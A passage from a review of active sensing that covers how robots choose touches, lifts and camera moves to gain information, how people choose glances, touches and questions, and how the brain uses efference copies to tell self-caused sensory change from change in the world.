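where $F_{\text{new}}$ is the Fisher information it expects from the action, $I_{\text{old}}$ is the information from all its touches so far, and $\mathbf 1$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the robot has information of 25 about the left side of a block and 1 about the right side, and another touch would add 5 to either. Touching the left side would yield $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\tfrac{5}{25})$, or 0.13 bits, and touching the right would yield $\tfrac12\log_2 6$, or 1.29 bits. The robot simulates a batch of possible pokes, keeps the ones with the highest scores, generates similar ones, and repeats. It then picks at random among the best.

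The method can't properly calculate how much past touches reveal about where the object is now, which its score requires. Doing so would mean running the contacts backwards, but physics alone can't determine whether a block at rest was always there or has just slid to a stop. Gordon and colleagues instead count each old touch as though the object had not moved since. This was good enough for blocks that slid a centimetre or two, but they don't expect it to work for a block that tips over.

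They compared the method with random pokes, measuring error by the distances between the estimated and true surfaces. In ten simulated trials with boxes 3 to 6 cm on a side, the informed robot's error was consistently below 4 mm after five actions. The random robot's error reached about 5 mm, a statistically significant difference. On the real robot, in six trials with a half-kilogram box, the errors were larger, but the informed robot was again significantly better after five actions.

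With more complex shapes in simulation, both methods reached 5 mm within eight actions. The random method needed three more actions than the other to get reliably below 1 cm, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. That comparison excludes one trial of the random method in which the robot's estimate lay completely outside the object and the robot missed twice.

Choosing touches well helped, but the estimation contributed more, since even random poking found the shape within eight seconds of touching. The study also began counting only after the first contact, which the researchers arranged by aiming a finger at the object's true position. A robot that didn't know where the object was would have to find it first, and a score calculated around a single best guess would not help it much.

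### Lifting and squeezing until the task is clear

PhysCaP, a system from National Taiwan University and NVIDIA Research, measures only what its task requires, whereas Gordon and colleagues' robot is designed to learn everything about a shape. *PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm with an ordinary gripper and no touch sensors. To weigh an object, the robot lifts its empty gripper by 15 cm, repeats the lift with the object, and calculates the mass from the difference in the forces at its joints. To measure stiffness, it squeezes the object and records how much further the gripper closes as the force increases.

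Three agents built on a large AI model control what the robot measures. The Planner looks at the scene, identifies what information is missing, and decides when the robot has enough. The Prioritizer removes pointless measurements and ranks the rest, and a coding agent writes the program that moves the arm. The ranking uses scores that the model assigns from general knowledge, for example that an unopened can is unlikely to be empty, and none of the agents calculates information gain.

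The researchers tested the system on three tasks, with ten trials each. The robot had to find the empty can among two sealed and two open ones, the ripe avocado among two green and two dark ones, and the stiffer of the two heavy blocks in a set of four that looked alike except in colour. The table gives the average number of measurements in successful trials, with the robot's running time in brackets.

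| Method | Empty can | Ripe avocado | Block for the bottom of a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure without a plan | 4.00 (397 s) | 4.00 (516 s) | 9.17 (1,019 s) |
| Planner alone, random order | 3.75 (368 s) | 4.13 (563 s) | 7.80 (853 s) |
| Planner and Prioritizer | 2.00 (257 s) | 2.00 (300 s) | 5.50 (573 s) |

The Planner was not very good at stopping. Alone, it needed 3.75 lifts on average, whereas a robot that lifted the cans in random order and quit on finding the empty one would need 2.5. Most of the reduction in lifts came from knowing where to start. Even the full system measured more cans than necessary, averaging two. If exactly one can is empty and the sealed ones are full, weighing one of the two open cans is enough to tell which is empty, so the second lift has an expected information gain of zero.

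The measurements were essential. When the AI model estimated the mass of five objects from a photograph, it was wrong by 152 g on average. Adding the raw joint forces did not significantly reduce its error. The formula that PhysCaP uses was wrong by only 38 g. The lightest full can weighed 193 g more than the empty one, so the formula could reliably tell full cans from the empty one, but the model often could not.

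Lin and colleagues also compared PhysCaP with three vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, on a simulated version of the can task. PhysCaP succeeded in 78% of 50 trials, and the three models in 0%, 4% and 23%. Picking one of the four cups at random would succeed about 25% of the time. The comparison shows that these models don't weigh things by default, but it's hardly fair, because PhysCaP received a mass reading after each lift, whereas the other models ran as released, with no training in weighing cups.

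### Moving to train the robot's own vision

A robot can also act to improve the network it sees with. The unknown is then what future images will look like, and an action is informative if it produces images the network can learn from. One example is the October 2026 study by Zarifis and colleagues, in which a learned baseline made prediction error a better reward for simulated robot arms. The full reward for each movement was

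$$r=\alpha\,e_V+\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\ \log e_W-\log b\right).$$

Here $e_V$ is the vision network's error in reconstructing the new image, $e_W$ is the world model's error in predicting it, and $b$ is a learned estimate of how large that prediction error usually is. The second term therefore rewards only movements whose results are harder to predict than expected.

Adding the prediction term also sped up learning. The arm needed about 4 million steps to reach the accuracy that a simpler reward, reconstruction error alone, reached in 10 million. Random movement ended with an error 25.9% higher than the simpler reward did, so most of the benefit came from having some measure of where the network did poorly, and the prediction term increased that benefit.

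The researchers first let the arm learn about its own body in an empty scene, then added objects. The arm with the full reward now pushed things further; the largest displacement averaged 17.9 cm instead of 12.2 cm. Its network's error was 17% lower on the objects and 24% lower on the arm itself, but only 5.6% lower over the whole image, which was mostly unchanging background. To check whether a better start alone explained the difference, Zarifis and colleagues gave the arm with the simpler reward the same initial vision network, and its error was still about 5% higher.

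The study was done entirely in simulation, with a fixed camera. Accurate reconstruction is also a modest goal, because a network can reconstruct a mug well without helping a robot pick it up. The study did not test whether its networks made a robot better at any task.

### Copying how people search

People often turn their heads, open drawers and bring things closer, and head-mounted cameras record this behaviour. A network trained to imitate it may learn to search without representing its uncertainty.

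In *Act, Sense, Act*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on 22 hours of such video, mostly of people cooking, and then on about an hour of demonstrations per task by a remotely controlled robot. The model predicts both head and hand movements and has a five-second memory. A separate output estimates whether the robot has found what it needs. When it has, the instruction changes from searching to handling.

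In the five tasks, a wheeled robot with two arms had to search in different ways. It had to turn its head to find a croissant, drive around to find a bin, open a cabinet to find a bottle, lift bowls to find a cylinder, and pull a peg closer before putting a ring on it. The model succeeded in 83.3% of 150 trials. The best of four existing methods, trained for the same tasks, succeeded in 16.7%. Several of these methods always turned the head the same way, and succeeded when the object happened to be there.

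| Training data or change to the model | Average success |
|---|---|
| No human video, 400,000 robot frames per task | 42.7% |
| 400,000 human frames, 400,000 robot frames per task | 72.0% |
| 800,000 human frames, 400,000 robot frames per task | 87.3% |
| 800,000 human frames, 100,000 robot frames per task | 83.3% |
| As in the row above, but without memory | 40.7% |

The human video replaced most of the robot data and evidently helped a great deal. Memory was just as important, which makes sense because without it a robot can't use where it has already looked to choose where to look next.

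It's less clear that the robot learned how to search from the video. The people who controlled it during the demonstrations followed set procedures, such as turning clockwise to find the bin and always lifting the right-hand bowl first. If someone began hiding the cylinder mostly under the left bowl, a robot with a belief about the cylinder's location could learn to start there. The copying robot would probably keep lifting the right bowl first until it received new demonstrations.

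The robot's behaviour does depend on what it sees, however. In a ten-minute test, it kept scanning the table when the researchers took the croissant away, fixed its gaze on the croissant when they put it back, and resumed scanning when they removed it again. This counts as closed-loop sensing because changing what the robot saw changed how it moved.

In *ActiveScale*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2026) used much more data, over 1,000 hours of first-person and robot recordings. Their robot has a third arm carrying a camera that follows the operator's head movements during demonstrations. They started from an existing model, π0.5, and gave it three earlier images along with the current one. They also trained it to work out where the camera was for each image, because the camera moves, and a bottle on the left of an earlier image isn't necessarily to the left of the table.

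The new model succeeded in 70% of trials on average, compared with 30% for π0.5, across five tasks such as taking a bottle out of a backpack or an object from under a table. Each model had 20 trials per task, and both trained on the same 150 demonstrations per task. When an object was under the table, π0.5 sometimes stalled, while the new model pointed its camera down and found it.

Researchers also ran ablations, tests in which they removed one component at a time. Using earlier images alone had mixed effects, and on the backpack task the robot did worse than with a single image. Training the model to estimate the camera's position improved performance on all five tasks compared with using earlier images alone. The 1,000 hours of additional data helped on average but did not raise the success rate on the task of putting vegetables in a pot, though the robot did place the lid more accurately.

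The two projects' success rates can't be compared because the robots and tasks were different. π0.5, the baseline in both, averaged 16% in one study and 30% in the other. Researchers are now trying to use more ordinary footage. *ActiveMimic* (2026) aims to learn from everyday first-person video recorded without headsets or other special equipment. In *ActiveBridge* (2026), Gu, Qin and colleagues train a model to predict both what a person will see next and how they will move.

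### Scores and imitation compared

In principle, the calculated scores have a clear advantage with unfamiliar objects. A coverage planner can scan a kettle without having been trained on kettles, and Gordon and colleagues' robot starts with no information about the shape it will touch. PhysCaP can also measure an object it has never handled, but it relies on familiar appearances to decide what to measure. If a can were empty but looked sealed, the Prioritizer would probably have the robot skip it. The imitation studies mainly varied where the target was hidden, so they give much less evidence of how their robots would search for, or inside, things unlike those in the demonstrations.

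Imitation learning requires most of its computing in advance. The model in *Act, Sense, Act* took three days to train on eight high-end graphics processors. Once trained, Zhou and colleagues' model generates 50 movements in about a fifth of a second on one consumer graphics card. The planner for moving objects takes almost half a second to choose one viewpoint, although it runs on an ordinary processor and requires no demonstrations. The difference in speed grows when a system must simulate each candidate action, as in the tactile study, or retrain a scene model after every photograph.

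The methods also differ in whether an engineer can find out why the robot looked somewhere. When the robot uses a calculated score, the engineer can check the score and see, for example, that the robot touched the right side of the block because it had the least information there. Chen and colleagues can display their coverage score as an image. PhysCaP's Prioritizer writes a short justification for each ranking, which is easier to read than a score but less trustworthy, since a language model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. An imitation model provides little by way of scores or justifications. *Act, Sense, Act* has an output for whether the search is over, but nothing that represents why the robot looked in a particular direction.

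None of these studies compares a calculated information score with imitation on the same robot and tasks, so nobody knows yet how much leaving out the score helps or hurts performance. The two imitation projects haven't been compared with each other either. Zhou and colleagues compared their model only with π0.5, because the developers of other recent models had not released everything needed to run them.

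Several experiments also leave out simple alternatives. Gordon and colleagues compared information gain with random poking, but not with a rule that touches whichever side the robot has touched least. Given how well coverage does with cameras, that rule might perform nearly as well as information gain. Lin and colleagues did not try replacing the Prioritizer's ranking with a calculated information gain, which would have shown whether general knowledge about cans can substitute for the calculation or would work better as its prior.

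## Whether people look, touch and ask where they will learn most

Engineers who train robots on video of people searching assume that people search well. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades, mostly by recording eye movements. In some experiments people look close to the most informative place, but in others they keep glancing at places where they have almost nothing left to find.

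### What would count as evidence

A viewer may look at the informative parts of a picture simply because, for example, they are bright or near the middle. In their review of the field, Yang and colleagues therefore set three further requirements for showing that a viewer is seeking information. The viewer's eye movements must change with the task. They must also suit the viewer's eyes and muscles, so that someone who loses central vision in dim light looks in different places than before. Finally, they must depend on what the viewer has already seen in the picture, which rules out a preplanned strategy.

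A viewer could meet all these conditions and still choose badly. To measure how good the choices are, researchers build a model that computes the best possible conclusions from what the viewer has seen, and then the best place to look next. It is better to compare the viewer's choices with the model's by how informative each glance was than by the distance between them, which can mislead. In *The Night Watch*, for example, shadows on the ground might reveal the time of day almost as well as the sky, so a viewer who looked down instead of up would be far from the model's choice but lose hardly any information.

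The best-known evidence that a person's task affects where they look comes from the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus, whose book appeared in English in 1967. He recorded a viewer's eye movements over a painting of a man returning unexpectedly to his family. When asked how old the people were, the viewer looked mainly at faces. Other questions, such as how long the man had been away, produced quite different patterns. Researchers have since been able to work out which question someone was answering from a recording of their gaze. This shows that gaze depends on the task, but not that people look where they will learn most, because a viewer who always checked faces for age and furniture for wealth, whatever the faces and furniture looked like, would produce the same result.

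Other researchers have studied how people search when their vision is impaired. In very dim light, or with an artificial blind patch at the centre of their gaze, people move their eyes in fundamentally different ways. One of the studies that Yang and colleagues review found that these movements were close to the best possible for the impaired eye. Patients with a disorder of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, moved their eyes as an ideal planner would if each movement took more effort than usual.

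### Searching for a hidden target

In 2005 Jiri Najemnik and Wilson Geisler compared human visual search with a model of an ideal searcher. People looked for a small striped patch in a field of random visual texture. The model took into account how well a person could detect the patch at each distance from the centre of gaze. After every glance it updated the probability that the patch was at each location, then selected the next glance to give the best chance of identifying the right location.

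The best place to look for a target is often not its most likely location. Suppose the target has a 40% chance of being at each of two neighbouring spots and a 20% chance of being at a third, far away. A glance between the two neighbouring spots may check both at once, even though the target can't be at the point between them.

The review *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* notes that people needed about as many glances as the model. The lengths of their first eye movements also had a similar distribution, and both people and the model tended not to return to places they had just looked at. But the study had only two participants and compared mostly totals and averages.

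Clarke and colleagues later matched human search with a model that doesn't calculate information. It draws each eye movement at random from those that people tend to make from the same part of the screen. *Inefficient Eye Movements* explains that this alternative is appealing because people choose a new place to look two or three times a second, which leaves little time to evaluate every possible glance. If evolution and experience have given people a good mixture of movements, drawing from it at random could be fairly efficient. The number of glances people make during a search therefore can't show whether they choose them for information.

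A middle position is that people follow the ideal strategy within tight limits. *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* (2021) found that a model predicted people's eye movements better when its memory and the length and accuracy of its eye movements were limited. Like the people, this model sometimes took more than 20 glances to find the target.

### Measuring each glance

In *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*, Yang, Lengyel and Wolpert (2016) scored each glance separately. Three participants judged whether an image was patchy or striped, with stripes either horizontal or vertical. A black mask covered the image, and whenever the participant's eyes settled on a spot, the computer revealed a small area there. After a random number of glances, the participant had to answer. The category depended on how far the colours extended in each direction,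 so no single spot could reveal it.

The researchers first fitted a model to each participant's answers to estimate what that person believed at each moment, including any mistaken beliefs. They then scored every possible next glance by its expected information gain about the category, using the form of the calculation that works from predicted observations. Finally, they calculated how many glances each way of choosing them took to collect the same amount of information.

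| Comparison | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|
| Participants against random glances | 2.93 |
| Participants against three simpler strategies | 1.81 to 1.92 |
| Ideal chooser with the participants' limitations, against participants | 1.45 |
| Ideal chooser with minimal noise, against participants | 2.48 |

The often-quoted figure that people are about 70% efficient at choosing where to look comes from the third row. The ideal chooser in that row had the participants' noisy perception and mistaken expectations, and its eye movements missed their targets by typical human amounts. Where it needed 20 glances, a participant needed 29. People do worse in the last row's comparison because the model there had much clearer perception and none of the biases.

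The simpler strategies imitated some features of the participants' gaze without the full loop. One of them used the places where the participant typically looked on each successive glance, but ignored what the participant had come to believe. The participants did almost twice as well as these strategies, which is the best evidence in the study that participants used what they had seen. A model that looked at whichever pixel was hardest to predict produced a pattern of glances that was negatively correlated with the participants' (between −0.43 and −0.62). Their gaze therefore fits a preference for reducible uncertainty over uncertainty in general.

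The researchers estimated beliefs from the participants' answers and measured the inaccuracy of eye movements in separate tests, so they did not tune the ideal chooser to match the gaze it had to predict. The choice of glances also affected accuracy. Participants gave fewer correct answers when the computer revealed random spots than when they chose the spots themselves, and more when it revealed the spots that the ideal chooser picked. One weakness is that the study had only three participants. Another is that the mask hid everything outside the revealed spots, whereas in ordinary vision people see a blurred version of everything around the point they are looking at and may use it to choose the next glance.

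This ideal chooser was greedy, and Hoppe and Rothkopf asked in 2019 whether people plan further ahead. Participants searched for a target inside shapes, with more or less time to look. A greedy searcher would make the same first glance however much time it had. The participants' first glance changed with the time and the shape, as a model that planned the whole sequence predicted. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment in which people planned up to three eye movements ahead, but could revise the plan if the scene changed and they had enough time.

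### Looking where there is little to learn

Morvan and Maloney (2012), in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, reduced search to a single decision. Three grey squares appeared in a row. The participant could look at one of them, and then a white dot appeared near the top or bottom of the left or right square, never the middle one. Participants earned money for correctly reporting whether it was at the top or bottom.

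Let $\psi(E)$ be the chance of a correct answer when the dot's square is at distance $E$ from the centre of gaze, and $\delta$ the spacing between neighbouring squares. Then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{middle})=\psi(\delta),\qquad P(\text{correct}\mid\text{side})=\tfrac12\psi(0)+\tfrac12\psi(2\delta).$$

Suppose a participant is always right when looking straight at the dot. If the squares are close together, she might be right 90% of the time from one space away and 60% from two. Looking at the middle then gives her a 90% chance of being right, and looking at a side gives her 80%. If the squares are further apart, those figures might fall to 60% and 50%, so she should look at a side, which gives her 75% instead of 60%.

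The researchers measured each participant's eyesight to work out where the switch should come. Four students took part in an experiment that varied the spacing, and two in one that varied the size of the squares. None of them switched. Each preferred either the middle or the sides, and did so about equally at every spacing or size. This reduced their expected winnings by 9% on average. When the researchers told them where to look, they earned about as much as the model had predicted, so the model's estimate of their eyesight was about right.

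Morvan and Maloney gave participants no feedback, so the participants couldn't discover the better strategy by trial and error. They did this because the ideal-searcher theory holds that people already know how well they see at each distance and use that knowledge. Morvan and Maloney suspect that Najemnik and Geisler's participants only seemed ideal, because a simple habit such as looking at the middle of a cluster of objects works well in many scenes. They also cite an experiment that artificially shifted people's point of sharpest vision. People then searched much worse than an ideal searcher would. That result is hard to reconcile with the good results in dim light, unless people have practiced enough in the dark to learn separate habits for it.

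Nowakowska, Clarke and Hunt (*Human visual search behaviour is far from ideal*, 2017) used a display where it should have been easy to choose where to look. Participants had to say as quickly as possible whether a line tilted 45 degrees to the right was present among hundreds of others. On one half of the screen the other lines all had similar angles, so the target would stand out even from the corner of the eye. On the other half the angles varied widely, so an ideal searcher would look only there.

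Only one of the 14 participants in the first experiment came close to doing so. When there was no target, each glance at the easy half went with an extra 0.36 seconds of search. A second experiment, with 14 more people, added displays that were easy or hard all over. If people merely liked to double-check, their time on a split display should have been the average of their times on the two uniform kinds. They took 21% longer. (The test statistic printed for this result appears to compare the ratio with zero instead of one, but the correct comparison, about 5.2, is still highly significant.)

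The glances at the easy half may have helped a little. In a pilot test, people who kept their eyes on the centre of an easy display were right 89% of the time when there was no target, compared with 98% for people who could look around in the second experiment. But the people in the second experiment were using glances to gain a little certainty about the easy half while reporting only 48% of the targets on the hard half of split displays.

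Nowakowska and colleagues acknowledged that the participants might have searched better with more incentive. The later *Inefficient Eye Movements* reported that turning the task into a game improved how people carried it out, but not their fixation strategy. Changing the objects made much more difference. In *Search strategies vary between different types of stimuli*, Nowakowska, Clarke and colleagues (2019) replaced the lines with desktop icons, using varied icons on one half of the screen and identical folders on the other. Every participant searched efficiently. Search remained efficient when the icons were grey or too coarse to recognise, but became less efficient with polygons. People can evidently avoid the uninformative half of a screen, but whether they do depends on the objects shown.

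People also differ in how well they choose where to look. *Does precrastination explain why some observers are suboptimal* (2024) notes that with the split display, some people search almost ideally, some search as if at random, and a third group mostly looks at the wrong half. Averaging everyone's gaze could therefore suggest that people search at random, though few of them do.

People also have to decide when to stop looking. Yang and colleagues report that people stopped at nearly the best moment in a task where sensory evidence built up slowly. People usually do worse in more abstract problems, such as choosing from a series of job candidates when they can't return to one they have rejected.

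### Matching the hand to the question

The evidence on touch is more consistent, at least for large differences between actions. In 1987 Susan Lederman and Roberta Klatzky asked blindfolded people to match objects by a named property and filmed their hands. The participants rubbed a surface sideways to judge its texture, pressed it to judge hardness, and rested a hand on it to judge temperature. They lifted an object to feel its weight, closed their hands round it to judge its general shape, and followed its edges to find its exact shape.

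The researchers then had people use each movement to judge each property. The movement people had chosen spontaneously was generally the most accurate or fastest, and for exact shape, following the edges was the only one that worked well enough.

These results meet the task requirement more convincingly than Yarbus's do, because they include a comparison with other possible actions. But people could produce them without calculating anything on the spot. They could have learned as children to rub for texture and lift for weight, much as an engineer gives a robot separate programs for lifting and squeezing. A stricter test would vary what the person had already felt. If a block's weight had just ruled out every material except two that differ in hardness, a person choosing actions to learn about the material should press the block rather than lift it again.

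Part of the contrast with eye movements may arise because a poor choice of action matters more in touch. Resting a hand on cloth reveals very little about its weave, so people who try it soon learn to rub instead. Morvan and Maloney's participants lost only 9% by looking in the wrong place, and in everyday life they could correct the mistake with another glance a third of a second later.

### Being right and being informed

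Even if people choose observations well, the score they follow may be something other than information gain. A close rival is probability gain, the expected improvement in the chance of giving the right answer:

$$\mathrm{PG}(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\max_x P(x\mid o,a)-\max_x P(x).$$

This is the value of information for someone who earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one.

The same action often does best on both scores, but not always. Suppose a birdwatcher has time to check one feature of a distant bird before naming its species. Of every 100 such birds in the area, 70 belong to a common species and 30 to a rare one. A red beak occurs in 40 of the common birds and none of the rare ones. A forked tail occurs in 56 of the common birds and 6 of the rare ones.

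| Feature | Expected information gain (bits) | Chance of being right afterwards | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.281 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Tail | 0.236 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

If she saw a red beak, she would be certain that the bird was common, which she would have guessed anyway. If the beak was not red, the two species would be equally likely and she could only guess. Checking the beak therefore gives her more information on average than checking the tail, but it never helps her name the bird. If she checked the tail and it was not forked, she would change her answer to "rare" and be right 24 times out of 38.

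Nelson and colleagues used cases like this in a 2010 study. Participants learned to sort pictures of imaginary plankton into two species by guessing and getting feedback. They could then reveal one of two features before deciding on the species. Probability gain was a better predictor of which feature they chose than information gain. Participants who instead read statistics giving the same probabilities behaved differently, so the result depends on how people learn the odds.

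The eye-movement studies don't all test the same score either. Najemnik and Geisler's model maximized the chance of identifying the target's location, whereas the model for patchy and striped images maximized information about the category. In an experiment with three categories, people's questions fitted a third rule, separating two categories at a time. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which people tested single hypotheses under time pressure but maximized information when they had more time. People may therefore have several ways of choosing what to find out and use the one that suits the situation.

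Probability gain is the right score for the birdwatcher if she has to answer immediately and all mistakes are equally bad, so someone who uses it in a single-question task is not necessarily bad at gathering information.

### Asking one's own questions

Answers to questions people choose themselves should be more useful to them than answers to someone else's questions. For example, a learner who suspects that an object's size determines its category may ask about an object close to the size where they think the categories divide. The answer will be much less useful to a learner who suspects that colour determines the category.

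Markant and Gureckis tested this idea in 2014. One group chose which objects to ask about while learning a rule for sorting them. Each person in a second group saw the same objects in the same order as someone in the first group, but did not choose them. According to Yang and colleagues, the finding shows that questions people choose themselves are, on average, more informative for them than questions others have chosen. The advantage appeared when a single feature decided the category, but disappeared when people had to combine two.

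The design rules out the simpler explanation that people who choose just get better examples. Extra attention is harder to rule out, although attention alone should have helped with both kinds of rule. Markant and Gureckis attribute the benefit to the fit between a question and the learner's current hypothesis. The theory of expected information gain also predicts that this fit matters, since the gain from a question depends on what the asker believes.

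*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) reports similar evidence about how people learn cause and effect. Adults chose which objects to put on a machine to find out which ones activated it. Adults usually struggle to identify a rule that requires two objects together, but they did substantially better when they could run their own tests. They still needed more tests for this rule than for one where a single object was enough. Part of the improvement may come from having more evidence, because most earlier experiments showed people only a limited set of observations. Some language models were nearly as accurate as the adults but often chose their tests less efficiently.

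### Exploring without a set task

In all these experiments, somebody told the participants what to find out, but infants choose for themselves. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds events that seemed to break the laws of physics, such as a ball passing through a wall or a toy car staying in the air with nothing under it. These infants then preferred to play with that object over a new one, and they more readily learned something new about it, such as a sound it made. Infants who had seen an ordinary event did not prefer the familiar object and learned less readily.

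How the infants handled the object is more informative than how long they held it. Those who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. Surprise alone would explain why they picked it up, but not why their actions depended on what they had seen. Banging tests whether an object is solid and dropping tests whether it falls, so the actions fit a search for information about the expectation that had failed. However, the experiment did not compare the infants' actions with those of an ideal explorer, so a simpler link between walls and banging could also explain them.

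In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) observed 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults playing Crafter, a computer game similar to Minecraft in which players collect materials, make tools and try to stay alive. The researchers explained the controls but gave no goal or score, and let people play for up to 20 minutes. They measured progress mainly by which achievements each player unlocked, and compared it with three quantities calculated from the recordings. State entropy measured how varied the player's situations were, empowerment measured how much the player could influence the game, and information gain measured the average novelty of the changes the player saw.

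Entropy, information gain and empowerment all correlated with progress in both age groups, but in children the correlation was weaker for information gain than for the other two. The preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), had reported a consistent link only for entropy and empowerment. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest that explorers might do best to seek variety first and control later.

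This is weak evidence against information gain in the usual sense, because the measure in the game counted novelty. Also, 77% of the children had already played Minecraft, and a player who knows how to make a pickaxe can make progress without discovering much. Progress also directly raises the other two measures, entropy and empowerment. A player with a pickaxe can reach new situations and change more of the world, so entropy and empowerment could be results of successful exploration as much as reasons for it.

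The same study trained artificial agents for a million steps each. Agents rewarded for novelty or varied situations explored less effectively than the adults, and they did not reach higher entropy or empowerment than an agent rewarded for unlocking achievements. Agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to perform about as well.

Among the ten children who talked to themselves often enough during play to analyse, those who spent a larger share of their remarks on goals, such as needing wood, unlocked achievements faster, with a correlation of 0.8. The share of remarks that were questions was not linked to how fast they unlocked achievements. With so few children, the researchers treat this as a lead to follow up. It suggests that some of the children had set themselves a task even without instructions, and that an experimenter who didn't know the task could easily misjudge which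 information was useful to them.

### From behaviour to an inner calculation

A person who always looks where expected information gain is highest may be calculating that gain or following a rule that picks the same places. In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) had participants search briefly shown displays without moving their eyes. The participants did slightly better than a model that made the best use of each location separately. Zhang and Geisler consider it implausible that the brain performs that model's computations, and they found that simple, fixed rules performed nearly as well. A good match with the ideal searcher, which Geisler helped create 20 years earlier, is therefore little evidence of how a person chooses where to look.

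People may sometimes explore without calculating what an option would reveal. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, analysed nearly 1.3 million choices by 1,392 people in a gambling task. People's choices became more variable when they had more turns left and so more opportunity to use what they learned. If this variability came from a hidden strategy, a flexible neural network should have been able to detect it. The networks predicted choices better than the usual model, but they were still less accurate when many turns were left. People seem to adjust how randomly they choose to how useful exploration would be, which is much easier than calculating what every option would reveal. However, a network can miss a pattern, especially one that depends on thoughts not reflected in earlier choices.

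Behaviour can more easily rule a calculation out. Morvan and Maloney's participants can't have been making accurate use of their peripheral vision, because their choices didn't change when its usefulness did. *Eye movements do not preferentially test inferences in the blind spot* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the small area of each eye that has no light receptors. The brain fills in this area with a guess, so looking directly at whatever falls there should be especially informative, yet people searching with one eye did not favour it. They may have mistaken the guess for real evidence, and could still have been maximizing information given that belief. An experimenter would need a separate measure of how sure participants were of what they saw to exclude this.

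The evidence that people look where they will learn most is strongest where simpler rules fail. In the experiment with patchy and striped images, participants outperformed rules that used only part of what they had seen, and they were about as efficient on the first day as on the last. They had practised recognising the full images beforehand but had hardly any time to learn by trial and error where to look, so they must have arrived with some way of choosing glances that took account of both the patterns and what they had already seen. This could be an approximate calculation of information gain, or a habit from years of looking at partly hidden objects that happens to suit these images. Testing the same people on patterns whose most informative places are not where everyday experience suggests, and scoring only their first few attempts, would help to distinguish these explanations.

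## Voluntary movement and telling self-caused change from outside change

When people turn their eyes, the whole image moves across the retina, yet they see a still room as still. If the eyes turn right, the room slides left in the field of view, just as it would if the eyes stayed put and the room moved left. *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect* notes that the retina's signal is the same in both cases.

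Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, called sensory change caused by the animal's own movement "reafference" and sensory change caused by the world "exafference". A single sense organ can register both. For example, organs that sense gravity respond in the same way whether an animal tilts itself by swimming or a wave tips it over (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021, *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*).

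### Commands the brain can copy

In this literature, a movement is voluntary if the agent chooses it for an expected effect and produces it with a command that the brain can copy. This definition does not address free will. Hoffmann (2018), in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, traces the first condition to the ideomotor principle, which William James set out in 1890. According to James, once someone has often experienced a movement's effect, the idea of that effect can start the movement.

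Hoffmann describes a 2004 experiment in which people pressed a key softly or hard, depending on a colour they saw, and each press triggered a tone. They responded faster when hard presses made loud tones and soft presses made quiet ones than when the pairing was reversed. Nobody had asked them to produce tones, and each tone came only after the press, so they must have anticipated the tone while preparing to move. This shows that an expected effect influences a movement, which is a weaker claim than James's.

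In the 19th century, Hermann von Helmholtz described how the scene appears to jump when someone closes one eye and gently pushes the other with a finger through the lid. The push is voluntary, but its command goes to the finger, and the brain has sent the eye muscles no command that would lead it to expect the image to shift. Helmholtz suggested that the brain normally compares the image's movement with an internal signal of its attempt to move the eye.

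Hoffmann reports that the physician Kornmüller paralysed people's eye muscles with curare and asked them to look right. Their eyes stayed still, but they saw their surroundings jump to the right.

| What happens | Command to the eye muscles | Image shifts | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eye turns normally | Yes | Yes | A still scene |
| A finger pushes the eye | No | Yes | A jump |
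| A paralysed eye tries to turn right | Yes | No | A jump to the right |

### Subtracting the predicted change

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain keeps a copy of each movement command, the efference copy, and uses it to cancel the reafference. As a calculation,

$$w=s-p,$$

where $s$ is the sensed change, $p$ is the change predicted from the efference copy, and $w$ is what remains for the world to explain.

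Suppose the eyes turn 10 degrees to the right. The table gives all shifts in degrees relative to the line of sight, with movement to the right as positive.

| What is in view | Sensed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A still room | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| A bird that flies 3 degrees to the right | −7 | −10 | +3 |
| A bird that the eyes follow exactly | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| A still room, with a prediction one degree too small | −10 | −9 | −1 |
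| The first bird, with the same faulty prediction | −7 | −9 | +2 |

The image of the bird that the eyes follow stays at the same point on the retina, but the calculation still gives the bird's full movement. With the faulty prediction, the whole room seems to slide one degree to the left and the first bird seems to fly less far than it does. For the paralysed eye, the same formula gives a jump of 10 degrees to the right, which is the sensed shift of 0 minus the predicted shift of −10.

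Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested the idea on flies. A fly reflexively turns to follow its surroundings if they drift past, which keeps its view steady. The view also drifts when the fly turns voluntarily, but the reflex doesn't pull the fly back. To test whether the reflex switches off during voluntary movement, the researchers twisted the fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed left and right in its view. The fly then kept circling in whichever direction it first turned, so the reflex must still have been working (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020, *A History of Corollary Discharge*).

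The fly circles because it subtracts the shift it expects to see from the shift it sees. If it turns 10 degrees to the left, it should see the world shift 10 degrees to the right, but its reversed eyes register a shift of 10 degrees to the left. Counting rightward shifts as positive, the difference is $-10-10=-20$. The fly responds as though the world had moved 20 degrees to the left, so it turns further left, which makes the error larger. The fly moved almost normally in darkness, according to *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, so the twisted neck alone did not cause the circling.

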